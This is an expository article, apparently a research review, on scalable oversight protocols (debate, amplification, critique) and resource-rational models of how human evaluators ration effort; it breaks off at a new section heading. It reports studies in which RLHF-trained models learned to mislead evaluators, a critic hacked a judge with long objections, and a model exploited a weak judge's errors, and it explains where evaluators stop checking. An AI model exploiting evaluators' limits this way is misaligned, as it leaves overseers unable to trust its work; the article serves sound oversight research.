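# Designing Scalable Oversight Around Resource-Rational Models of the Human Evaluator

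## Scalable oversight and the work it asks of people

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people give accurate feedback on AI work they could not judge well unaided. Developers need it because they rely on human judgment to train language models. Nobody has a formula for sound advice or a fair summary, so developers show people samples of a model's output, ask which ones are good, and train the model towards whatever those people approve. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict the human verdicts, then trains the main model to score well with it. The evaluator is the person whose verdict counts, either in training or in deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

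### When approval stops tracking quality

RLHF works as long as the evaluator can tell good output from output that only looks good. When the evaluator cannot, both earn the same reward, so a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing without getting better at the task.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 experienced readers check a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten engineering and computer science students check programs, with ten minutes each. The participants judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both times, readers accepted 47 percent of the answers before RLHF and 70 percent afterwards,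 in the version whose reward model came from public chatbot ratings. For programs, the figure rose from 30 to 48 percent. Reduced effort does not explain the increase, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

In a pilot of the programming task, the students mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read, so the students relied on their tests even more. The reading result supports the same conclusion and is closer to ordinary practice, because the programming reward was designed to imitate a known shortcut.

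Adding evaluators would not help much, because these mistakes are systematic. People make them in the same direction, so averaging many verdicts does not remove them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect more training to make the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive optimisation for approval tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

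### Three protocols and one long report

A protocol is the set of rules that determine who says what in an oversight procedure, what the evaluator sees, and what they must decide. Most of the literature covers three families of protocol, and one example can illustrate all of them.

Suppose an AI system writes a hundred-page report recommending that a city build a tram line, with 400 pages of surveys attached. The report's only error is on page 61, which gives the load limit of an old bridge on the route as 60 tonnes. The attached survey of the bridge gives 40 tonnes, and a full tram weighs 50. An evaluator has an afternoon to decide whether the city can rely on the report. Working alone, she would have to read all 500 pages, remember the figure from page 61 when she reached the one in the survey, and notice that they disagree.

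In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two AI systems argue in front of a human evaluator, called the judge. Both systems receive the question and commit to an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge awards the win to whichever gave the most true and useful information. Because only one system can win, each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes.

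Here one debater defends the report and a challenger attacks it by citing the two load limits. The defender replies that engineers strengthened the bridge after the survey. The challenger quotes the works contract, which covers only the northern span. Because a debate follows a single line of dispute, the judge has read a few sentences and two or three excerpts instead of 500 pages. The excerpts have to be genuine, and Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless if a debater can fake what it reveals. The judge still has to remember that the defender stopped contesting the 40-tonne figure by bringing up the strengthening, compare the contract's wording with the defender's reply, and then decide. She must also rule against a debater for one exposed flaw, however good the debater's other points were, which many people will find unnatural. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might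 keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after that debater had been caught misleading her on a duller one.

Recursive decomposition keeps splitting a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge each piece. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version called iterated amplification. A person receives a question, writes a subquestion and gets an answer from the current AI system. The person repeats this a set number of times, then answers the original question without needing to see the whole document it is about. The system then learns to give that final answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round of training.

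For the tram report, the evaluator might ask whether the costs add up, whether the passenger forecast is plausible, and whether the structures on the route can bear the trams. That last question splits into one per bridge, and each of those into two look-ups, the limit in the report and the limit in the survey. Comparing 60 with 40 takes a second. The difficult work is at the top level, where she must decide what to ask before she knows where the problem is. If she doesn't think to ask about structures, she will miss the false claim. She must then read the answers, keep them in mind together and weigh them, which involves judgments of value as well as fact. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program to do the splitting, and acknowledged that this gave no evidence on whether people can split up real tasks.

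Critique is the simplest of the three. The evaluator gets the report plus an AI-written list of its flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) relies on the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding one. Suppose the list for the tram report has eight entries: six quibbles, one mistaken objection and the bridge problem. The evaluator reads all eight, looks up the passages, compares the figures and decides which objections matter. She must also decide how far to trust the pages the list does not mention.

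In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people given model-written critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than people working alone. The summaries were at most a paragraph long and the source texts a few pages, far short of 500 pages. The researchers also found signs that large models could detect flaws without describing them, so a short list of critiques is weak evidence that a report has few flaws.

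People don't have time to judge every training example, so both 2018 papers planned to train another model to imitate the evaluator's decisions and do most of the work. If that model copies the evaluator's habits along with her good judgment, a shortcut she took in a few hundred cases will affect the reward in all the others.

### Are lies harder to defend than to refute?

Debate rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues put in one line: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can get true answers from debaters far more capable than she is. (They backed the idea with results from complexity theory that assume ideal players and a judge who makes no errors.)

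The intuition is that a lie has to fit with everything around it. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a photograph that two human debaters can see and the judge cannot. One debater says truthfully that it shows a cat, and the other says it shows a dog. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the rules allow a debater to reveal. Irving and colleagues played this only informally, with no formal experiment, and found lying extremely difficult against people who knew the game. The photograph is also an easy case, because the dispute ends in something the judge can simply look at. A dispute about the bridge can end that way too, but one about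 whether the tram line is worth its cost probably can't.

Their own list of worries is long, and much of it concerns the judge:

- People show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. The studies that Irving and colleagues cited disagreed on whether time pressure affects it.
- A judge may be able to check each step of a debate and still lose the thread. They imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time.
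- Many judgments require weighing several lines of evidence, and a debate follows one.
- The judge's opinion may swing with each new statement and never settle. They pointed out that researchers can at least measure this, by asking for her view along the way.

They suggested remedies, such as voting panels and better selection and training of judges, and said that whether people are good enough for the job is an empirical question. They wrote that an honest admission of ignorance would be fine, but a successful lie could be disastrous. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues still criticized existing protocols for assuming that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every piece.

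Recent work with a model as the judge gives this worry some support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether its solutions were right. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. These gains required a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. This is judge hacking, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A human judge will have different weaknesses,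 which this experiment cannot identify.

### Testing oversight on people

Testing these protocols on people is awkward because the questions must be too hard for the judge, but someone else must know the right answers.

One solution is information asymmetry, in which the AI can read a text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the tram case, the debaters would have the surveys and the judge would have only the report. This setup is convenient, but a well-chosen quotation is much more likely to make up for a missing document than for a failure to understand engineering.

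Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Experimenters commonly assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is a weak baseline, because saying that debate beats it amounts to saying that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Comparing debate with a judge working alone is no fairer under information asymmetry, because that judge has seen less of the text.

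In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a different approach, called sandwiching, from an earlier proposal. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and only afterwards do experts judge how well they did. This puts the participants in roughly the position everyone will be in once AI systems outperform experts too.

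In a first trial, which used an answer key in place of the experts, participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions. Their accuracy rose from 57 percent alone to 75 percent with the assistant, which reached 66 percent at best by itself. Their confidence rose more, from 54 to 80 percent. The trial had only four people per task after the researchers excluded an unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which no one overseeing a superhuman system could do. Even so, some accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to object and had limited means of checking.

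### The question and three answers to it

All of these protocols reduce what the evaluator has to read or show her where to look. She still has to spend time and effort verifying claims, and the protocols leave open what she will do when this takes more than she is willing to give. This raises the question of whether designers should build oversight around an explicit model of how she spends her effort and which shortcuts she takes. The leading candidate for such a model is resource rationality, a theory from cognitive science that says people use the mental strategy that best balances expected benefit against the time and effort of thinking.

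One approach is to model the evaluator, predict where her attention will run out, and shape the protocol to fit. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, includes questions of this sort, such as whether raters can learn how much time each choice deserves. A second approach is to assume as little as possible about her and look for guarantees that hold despite her quirks. Christiano and colleagues took a similar view, offering amplification partly as a way to avoid modelling human cognition, a problem they thought extremely complex and impossible to settle from the available evidence. The third is to test protocols with real people and keep whichever yields the best judgments, whether or not anyone can explain why.

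## Resource rationality: how limited time and effort explain shortcuts

Resource rationality came out of an argument about whether people are rational. The traditional standard, expected utility theory, requires a person to consider every available action, estimate how likely each is to lead to each outcome, and choose the action with the best average result. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people depart from this standard, and from the laws of probability, in consistent directions. They attributed these biases to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead.

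Psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) set out a way to derive the heuristic from the problem a person faces and the limits of their mind.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that nobody could meet the traditional standard of rationality. Choosing the best move in chess, for example, would mean looking through about 10^120 continuations. Simon proposed bounded rationality instead, in which a good strategy has to suit both the environment and the mind that uses it. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 can take the second one if all its payouts are above $5, without looking at the other five.

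Simon stated this as a principle but didn't specify how to calculate what counts as good enough. Computer scientists developed the mathematics from the late 1980s, while working out how a machine with limited hardware should act in real time. They defined the best program for a machine as the one that performs at least as well as any other program the machine could run. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same definition to the brain.

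### The formula

For a single decision or judgment, the resource-rational strategy is:

h⋆ = arg max over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

In words, it is the strategy with the largest gap between the expected value of its result and the expected cost of using it. The symbols mean the following:

- h is a mental strategy, and H_B is the set of strategies that the brain B can run. Counting and remembering are available to most people, but exact probability calculations are not.
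- u(result) is how much the person values the decision or belief she ends up with.
- t_h is how long the strategy takes, and ρ stands for the mental resources it ties up in the meantime, such as attention.
- λ is what those resources would be worth if she spent them on something else, per unit of time.
- 𝔼 marks an average. Both averages depend on the strategy, the brain, the environment and the starting situation, which includes what she has observed and what she already believes.

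Suppose a shopper is choosing a kettle. Comparing prices takes her one minute and on average gets her a kettle worth £20 more to her than she pays. Reading reviews takes 40 minutes and raises that average to £23. The traditional standard ignores the time and effort spent thinking, so by that standard she should always read the reviews. But if a minute of her attention is worth 10p, comparing prices leaves her with £19.90 and reading reviews with £19, so comparing prices is the rational choice. At 5p a minute, the figures are £19.95 and £21, and she should read the reviews.

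Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people develop strategies that suit the situations they usually meet, mostly through evolution, childhood and practice, so they don't have to solve this formula in their heads. Because experience is limited, Lieder and Griffiths also give a weaker version of the formula, in which a strategy only has to be the best one given what a person could learn about her environment. A habit that works well in ordinary life can therefore fail badly in an unfamiliar task without contradicting the theory.

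### When to stop thinking

The formula compares whole strategies, but a person can also decide as she goes along whether to think a little more. Researchers model this as a metalevel Markov decision process. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, a person takes an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. At the metalevel, the state is what she currently believes and the actions are thoughts, such as recalling another example or comparing two prices. Each thought takes time or effort and may change her beliefs. The other available action is to stop thinking and pick whichever option now looks best.

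The stopping rule is to keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time and effort required. More thought can improve a decision only by changing it. Say the shopper thinks kettle A is worth £20, while kettle B is equally likely to be worth £16 or £22. If she stops now, she takes A. If she looks into B, half the time she will find that it is worth £2 more and switch, so looking is worth £1 on average. She should look if she values the time and effort at less than £1. If B could only be worth £16 or £19, she would take A either way, so looking would be worth nothing, however little effort it took.

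Real problems are harder because a thought may be useful only in combination with later ones. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people simplify by judging each thought only on its immediate benefit. Lieder, Griffiths and others have since written programs that look further ahead and work out a near-optimal strategy.

One of these programs produced a heuristic that psychologists had not described before. In the task, participants chose between bets and had to click to reveal each payoff. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the others, the program uncovered only the payoffs for that outcome and stopped at the first one that was high enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used this strategy on the kind of problem for which it is optimal. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because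 the program derived the strategy before anyone had looked for it in people.

### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Anchoring is one of the biases Tversky and Kahneman first described. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate. The estimates were too close to the wheel's irrelevant number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon.

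Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) argued that stopping early can be the best use of limited time. In their model, a person makes a series of small changes to her estimate, mostly keeping the ones that make it more plausible. Given enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate. But every step takes the same time, and the early steps remove most of the error while the later ones remove very little.

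Suppose someone's first guess is off by 16 minutes, each adjustment halves the error, and an adjustment is worth her time only if it removes more than 3 minutes of error. The first adjustment removes 8 minutes and the second removes 4. A third would remove only 2, so she stops with an estimate that is still 4 minutes too close to the anchor. If errors matter twice as much, an adjustment only has to remove more than a minute and a half of error to be worth her time. She then makes the third adjustment and ends up off by 2 minutes. People should therefore adjust more when errors matter more, and less when their time is more valuable.

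*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested this with two online experiments. Participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus, given ten past departure times, the timetable, and the time he reached the stop. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, which counted towards a small cash bonus. Every participant completed four versions of the task, one with no penalty, one with a penalty of 30 points for each second taken, one with a penalty of 10 points for each unit of error, and one with both penalties.

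The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and gave them no anchor. Lieder and colleagues estimated from the pattern of errors that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes. The second experiment had 43 participants, who were asked ahead of each prediction whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time. They predicted a delay of 10.0 minutes on average when that time was early and 12.1 minutes when it was late.

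The table gives the percentage of the distance from the starting guess to the correct answer that participants covered.

| Penalties | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| Errors only | 57.8 | 44.4 |
| Time only | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Both | 42.5 | 32.0 |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for taking time. The result with supplied anchors is more surprising, because earlier researchers had found that paying people for accuracy did little to reduce the bias from such anchors.

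The differences between the percentages are easier to interpret than the percentages themselves. The correct answer on each trial was a departure time drawn at random from a realistic range, so nobody could have worked it out by thinking longer, and even an ideal forecaster would have fallen well short of 100 percent. This randomness doesn't explain why adjustment changed with the penalties, because the researchers varied the bus data independently of the penalties.

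The results of the time-only version don't fit the theory well. Errors carried no penalty, so participants would have scored highest by clicking anywhere immediately, yet they still moved about a fifth to a quarter of the way to the right answer. They may have cared about being right for its own sake, or carried on out of habit. Lieder and colleagues also point out that they tried only two levels of each penalty, so their results fit equally well with people fine-tuning their effort or switching between one fast and one slow way of estimating.

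### Why one mental sample can be enough

A second line of work concerns how many possibilities people consider before they choose. It began with a 2006 study in which Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The typical answer was close to the best possible statistical prediction. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that this was an average over many people, and that individuals who each know only a little could produce the same pattern by using a simple rule of thumb.

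In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether people are wrong to consider only one or a few possibilities, as they often seem to do. The researchers describe thinking as drawing samples. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines possible traffic conditions, with likelier ones coming to mind more often. She does this one or more times and takes the route that most often came out best.

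Let p be the probability that the better-looking route is faster. An ideal reasoner always picks that route and is right with probability p. A driver who draws one sample picks it with probability p and the other route with probability 1 − p, so she is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.7, she is right 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the ideal reasoner.

The driver doesn't know p in advance. Vul and colleagues assume that every value from a half to one is equally likely. On that assumption, the driver will be right 50 percent of the time with no samples, 67 percent with one, 70 percent with three and 75 percent with an unlimited number, so most of the improvement comes from the first sample.

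Samples also take time that she could spend on the next decision. Suppose a right decision wins a point, a wrong one loses a point, acting on a decision takes five seconds, and each sample takes one second. With one sample per decision, she makes ten decisions a minute and earns about 3.3 points. With three, she makes seven and a half and earns 3.0. Three samples are better only when acting is slow compared with sampling. If acting takes 20 seconds, for example, she earns slightly more per minute with three samples than with one. According to Vul and colleagues, a person who wins and loses equal amounts does best with a single sample when acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

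When wrong answers carry no penalty, drawing even one sample before each choice can lower a person's total earnings. Vul and colleagues imagine someone who has 100 seconds, earns a dollar for each correct choice, and needs one second for each action and each sample. By guessing at random, she can make 100 choices and earn about $50. If she draws one sample before each choice, she has time for only 50 choices and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

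Always drawing the same number of samples is wasteful, because if the first three of five agree, the last two are unnecessary. Vul and colleagues also tested two rules for stopping early, either when one option leads by a set margin or when one reaches a set count. The best version of each rule used nearly the same number of samples on average as the best fixed number. Choosing among more options, up to 32, calls for more samples when each takes little time, but one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times.

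If people are managing their effort, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next. When one outcome occurs 70 percent of the time, the best policy is to guess it every time, but people often guess it only about 70 percent of the time, as they would if they relied on a single sample. Vul and colleagues estimated the number of samples behind each guess from how close participants came to the best policy, and compared it with how much money a better policy would have earned. The correlation was 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

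This evidence supports the prediction only moderately, because nobody observed the samples directly and studies that paid more may have differed in other ways. The calculation also depends on how long a sample takes. Vul and colleagues thought a ratio of about ten was reasonable for laboratory tasks, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few tenths of a second, but they called this speculation.

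Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. A person who imagines only one outcome of Russian roulette will imagine an empty chamber five times out of six and conclude that pulling the trigger is fine. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might compensate by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which would also help explain why people overestimate the frequency of dramatic events. Vul and colleagues also don't claim that all thinking works by small samples. People seem to draw on much more than a few samples when they judge how similar two things are or how likely something is.

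### Rational inattention in economics

Economists developed a related theory, rational inattention, to explain why people react slowly and unevenly to freely available information. Christopher Sims proposed in 2003 that attention is the scarce resource. A bank customer may keep spending as her balance falls, even though she could check it at any time, because she has more important things to attend to.

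Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, give the standard set-up. A person chooses what to learn before she acts, and maximises her expected payoff minus the cost of the information:

𝔼[payoff] − κ · I

Here I is the average reduction in her uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, and κ is the penalty for each unit. Learning how a fair coin landed removes one bit, while learning something she was already 99 percent sure of removes much less.

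Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that someone who solves this problem makes choices that follow a version of the logit rule, a formula that economists already used to describe imperfect choices:

P(a | x) = P(a) · exp(u(a, x)/κ) ÷ Σ P(b) · exp(u(b, x)/κ)

P(a | x) is the probability that she chooses option a when the true situation is x, and u(a, x) is what a is worth in that situation. P(a) is how often she chooses a overall, which reflects what she believed before looking, and the sum covers every option b. If two options look equally good beforehand and one is actually better by κ, she picks the better one 73 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent when the difference is three times κ, so she rarely makes large mistakes. When the difference is a tenth of κ, she picks the better option only 52 percent of the time, which makes small mistakes nearly as common as correct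 choices.

Lieder and Griffiths treat rational inattention as one member of the resource-rational family, but its standard version measures effort by how much uncertainty a person removes, regardless of how she removes it. If she thinks a mathematical conjecture has an even chance of being true, settling it counts as the same effort as seeing how a coin landed, since both remove one bit of uncertainty. Resource rationality measures effort by the mental steps involved, so settling the conjecture counts as far more. Rational inattention is easier to calculate with and predicts how often people will choose wrongly, but identifying the procedure they follow, which is the goal of resource rationality, requires many more assumptions about the mind.

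The standard version also treats all information alike, but people tend to concentrate on a few facts and ignore the rest. In Gabaix's model of limited attention, by contrast, a person considers only the variables that matter enough to justify the effort and assumes that the others have their usual values.

Managing attention well doesn't guarantee good decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that free, informative advice can make a person's final choices worse, because it can leave her confident enough to stop looking when her own search would have told her more. She is still better off overall because she saves the effort, but someone who judges only her decisions will see them get worse. Chen and colleagues also show that advice can worsen choices in this way when there are three possible situations, but not when there are only two, such as a patient being ill or well.

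### Objections to the theory

Critics can fairly ask whether the theory rules anything out. Nobody can directly observe what a minute of someone's time is worth to them, and a researcher who is free to choose that value can justify almost any behaviour. In the kettle example, an observer who sees the shopper compare prices can conclude that her time is worth 10p a minute, and one who sees her reading reviews can conclude that it is worth 5p. Lieder and Griffiths's procedure allows some of this. A researcher assumes a set of mental operations and the time and effort they take, derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

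The best reply is to fix the model's penalties before looking at the behaviour. The bus experiments did this in part by setting the penalties themselves, although the predictions still covered only the direction of the change. The computer-derived betting strategy is another case. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023) took settings from an earlier group's behaviour and used them to design help for new participants. Lieder and Griffiths also describe resource rationality as a method for building models, not a finished theory of the mind. This is reasonable, but it means that a failed prediction counts against one model and leaves the framework untouched. Anyone relying on a prediction therefore has to look at how that particular model has performed.

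People may also fail to make the best use of their limited time and effort. In planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but their behaviour matched the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. If that pattern is general, resource-rational models will be better at predicting how well someone does than what she does next. People also sometimes put in too much effort. When they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and can earn more by answering quickly, they collect more evidence than they would under the optimal stopping rule.

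Resource rationality also faces a regress, because working out how much to think takes thought, and so does working out how much thought to give to that. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people mostly inherit or learn their strategies, and may use rough rules to choose between them. They therefore expect behaviour to be approximately optimal at best, and say it is too early to know how close people come. Their answer is plausible for familiar tasks, where people have had feedback on their mistakes. It gives much less reason to expect good strategies in a new kind of task, or in one where people never discover their mistakes.

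Other biases seem to come from what people want to believe. A patient may ask for a second test after an unwelcome result but accept a welcome one without question. A second test takes the same effort in both cases, so saving effort doesn't explain the difference. A difference in stakes sometimes does, for example if a false alarm would lead to needless surgery. A defender of the theory can also include the value of comfortable beliefs in u(result), but that gives the researcher one more quantity to adjust after the fact.

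Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Lieder and Griffiths note that researchers have explained some apparent cases of it as strategies that suit people's usual surroundings, without assuming that people want a particular answer to be true. The experiments on buses and guessing games can't show how far those explanations extend, because the participants had no reason to prefer one answer to another. Raising the reward for accuracy would be a more direct test. A bias that comes from saving effort should shrink as people think harder, but people with a stake in the answer may use the extra thought to defend the one they prefer.

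To be useful for scalable oversight, resource rationality would have to predict in advance which claims an evaluator will leave unchecked and in which direction her verdict will err as a result.

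## The case for building protocols around a model of the evaluator's effort

Every oversight protocol depends on expectations about the evaluator. A designer who gives the evaluator a list of eight flaws expects her to read all eight, and one who allows a debate ten rounds expects her to still be comparing statements in the tenth. People who favour modelling the evaluator want designers to state and quantify these expectations, then choose the protocol's rules to match. Most of them ask for cognitive science in general, but the idea of modelling her effort comes largely from researchers who study AI-assisted work.

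### Calls for a science of the evaluator

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made the general argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments she couldn't have thought of, and who drops a bias once someone points it out, should reach better verdicts with debaters than without them. But debate may worsen the verdicts of a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm her prejudices, because debaters who want to win will play to them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this an intuition and said it was unclear whether people are above it.

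One of Irving and Askell's informal trials shows why a designer might want to know what the judge is thinking. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but did not know the judge was confused. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

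Irving and Askell put seven questions to social scientists: how well untrained people judge, how to identify good judges, whether the skill carries over between subjects, whether training improves it, which kinds of question people answer most reliably, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and how judges should work together. They wanted experiments to answer these questions and announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run them. They listed limited cognitive capacity as one reason people give wrong answers, but offered no theory of how people allocate it.

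AISI treats the problem as one of mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that people who follow their own aims still produce the result the designer wants. In its version, an AI system knows more than the people rating it, its outputs have a quality that someone could in principle establish, and weaker AI systems may help the raters. AISI's questions include:

- Should developers give more weight to judgments that raters feel sure of, or to raters whose confidence is usually justified?
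- Do groups of raters do better when developers pool their answers, or when the raters discuss a case first?
- Does giving raters more time improve training enough to make up for having fewer judgments? Very easy and very hard choices both deserve a quick answer, and AISI asks whether people judging AI work treat them that way.
- Laypeople partly judge human experts by tone and confidence. Are there similar signals for AI systems?
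- When raters can question the AI system, do they ask the questions that would tell them most?
- Do raters ignore AI assistance or follow it slavishly, compared with what its accuracy warrants?
- Can auditors stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine?

In May 2026, *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and colleagues, called for a research programme on five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, conflicting values, limited attention and throughput, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of verifying work that takes expertise. Several of these are about effort, but the paper leaves open which theory should address them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal, Voudouris and a partly different group ask what human feedback measures, given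 that people satisfice and so stop searching early. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues likewise treat under- and over-reliance on AI help as a question for psychology, cognitive science and human-computer interaction, among other fields.

A Brown University project, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, comes closer to an explicit model. The researchers give one side of a debate an advantage, such as a particular type of argument, then move it to the other side and see whether the winner changes. A statistical model estimates how much each bias sways the verdict. They aimed to finish a first version, including a dataset and a modelling framework, by September 2026. This design can show that judges favour a certain kind of argument, but finding out when they stop reading would take different measurements, such as how long they spend on each statement.

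Alignment research has used the term "resource-rational" to describe saving the AI system's effort, rather than the human evaluator's. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues consider AI systems that have to act in ways that people with different values could agree to. Working out the ideal agreement every time would take too long, so they propose that the system use quicker approximations when less is at stake.

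The case for modelling effort in particular is that it responds to circumstances. An evaluator who is saving effort will behave differently when the AI system becomes more accurate, its answers get longer or her pay changes. A designer who has only measured how evaluators worked with last year's system can't tell which of their habits will persist with the next system. Waiting to find out may be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues argue that for some of the hardest tasks, including much of alignment research, an AI system has to perform well the first time, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the error. Their argument concerns how to train AI systems, but it applies to evaluators too, because a designer needs to know beforehand if a protocol will stop working when evaluators stop checking.

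### When checking stops being worth it

A very small model is enough to produce a prediction of this kind. Suppose an AI system's answer is right with probability p. Checking it takes effort worth c and, if the answer is wrong, finds the error with probability d. A caught error is worth V to the evaluator, and checking never makes her reject a right answer. The check benefits her only if the answer is wrong and she spots the error, so she should check when

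(1 − p)dV > c

This is the resource-rational choice when her only strategies are checking and accepting. The table shows the results when d is 0.6 and V is 10, with missed errors as a percentage of all answers.

| Situation | p | Expected benefit of checking | c | What she does | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Checks | 4% |
| More accurate system | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Accepts | 5% |
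| More accurate system with a critique | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Checks | 2% |
| Original system with wordy answers | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Accepts | 10% |

The more accurate system makes half as many errors, but more errors go undetected because the evaluator stops checking. She stops once accuracy passes about 91.7 percent, and undetected errors then jump from 3.3 to 8.3 percent of answers. Accuracy has to reach 96 percent before unchecked answers are as reliable as the original system's checked answers. A critique that points her to the right passage makes checking worthwhile again. Wordy answers make her stop checking even though the system is no less accurate.

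She has a good reason to stop checking the better system. If each missed error loses her 10 points, she loses 0.9 points per answer with the original system, 0.4 from missed errors and 0.5 from the effort of checking. With the better system, she loses only 0.5. But if a missed error does the developer 100 points of harm, because it ends up in the training of a widely used model, the developer's loss rises from 4 points per answer to 5. Given the developer's stakes, she should keep checking until the system is right more than 99 percent of the time.

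The example also separates how often the AI system is right from how often people catch its errors, which an average accuracy figure combines. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on safety-related questions and took the most common answer from each group of three. Raters were right 62.5 percent of the time without help, 61.7 percent with three candidate answers from an AI system, and 64.5 percent with the task divided into partly pre-filled subtasks. But on the questions that the AI systems got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the first kind of help and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the second. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the drop. If it did, it made raters worse at catching the AI's errors, which oversight depends on,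 while their overall accuracy hardly changed.

### What a designer can change

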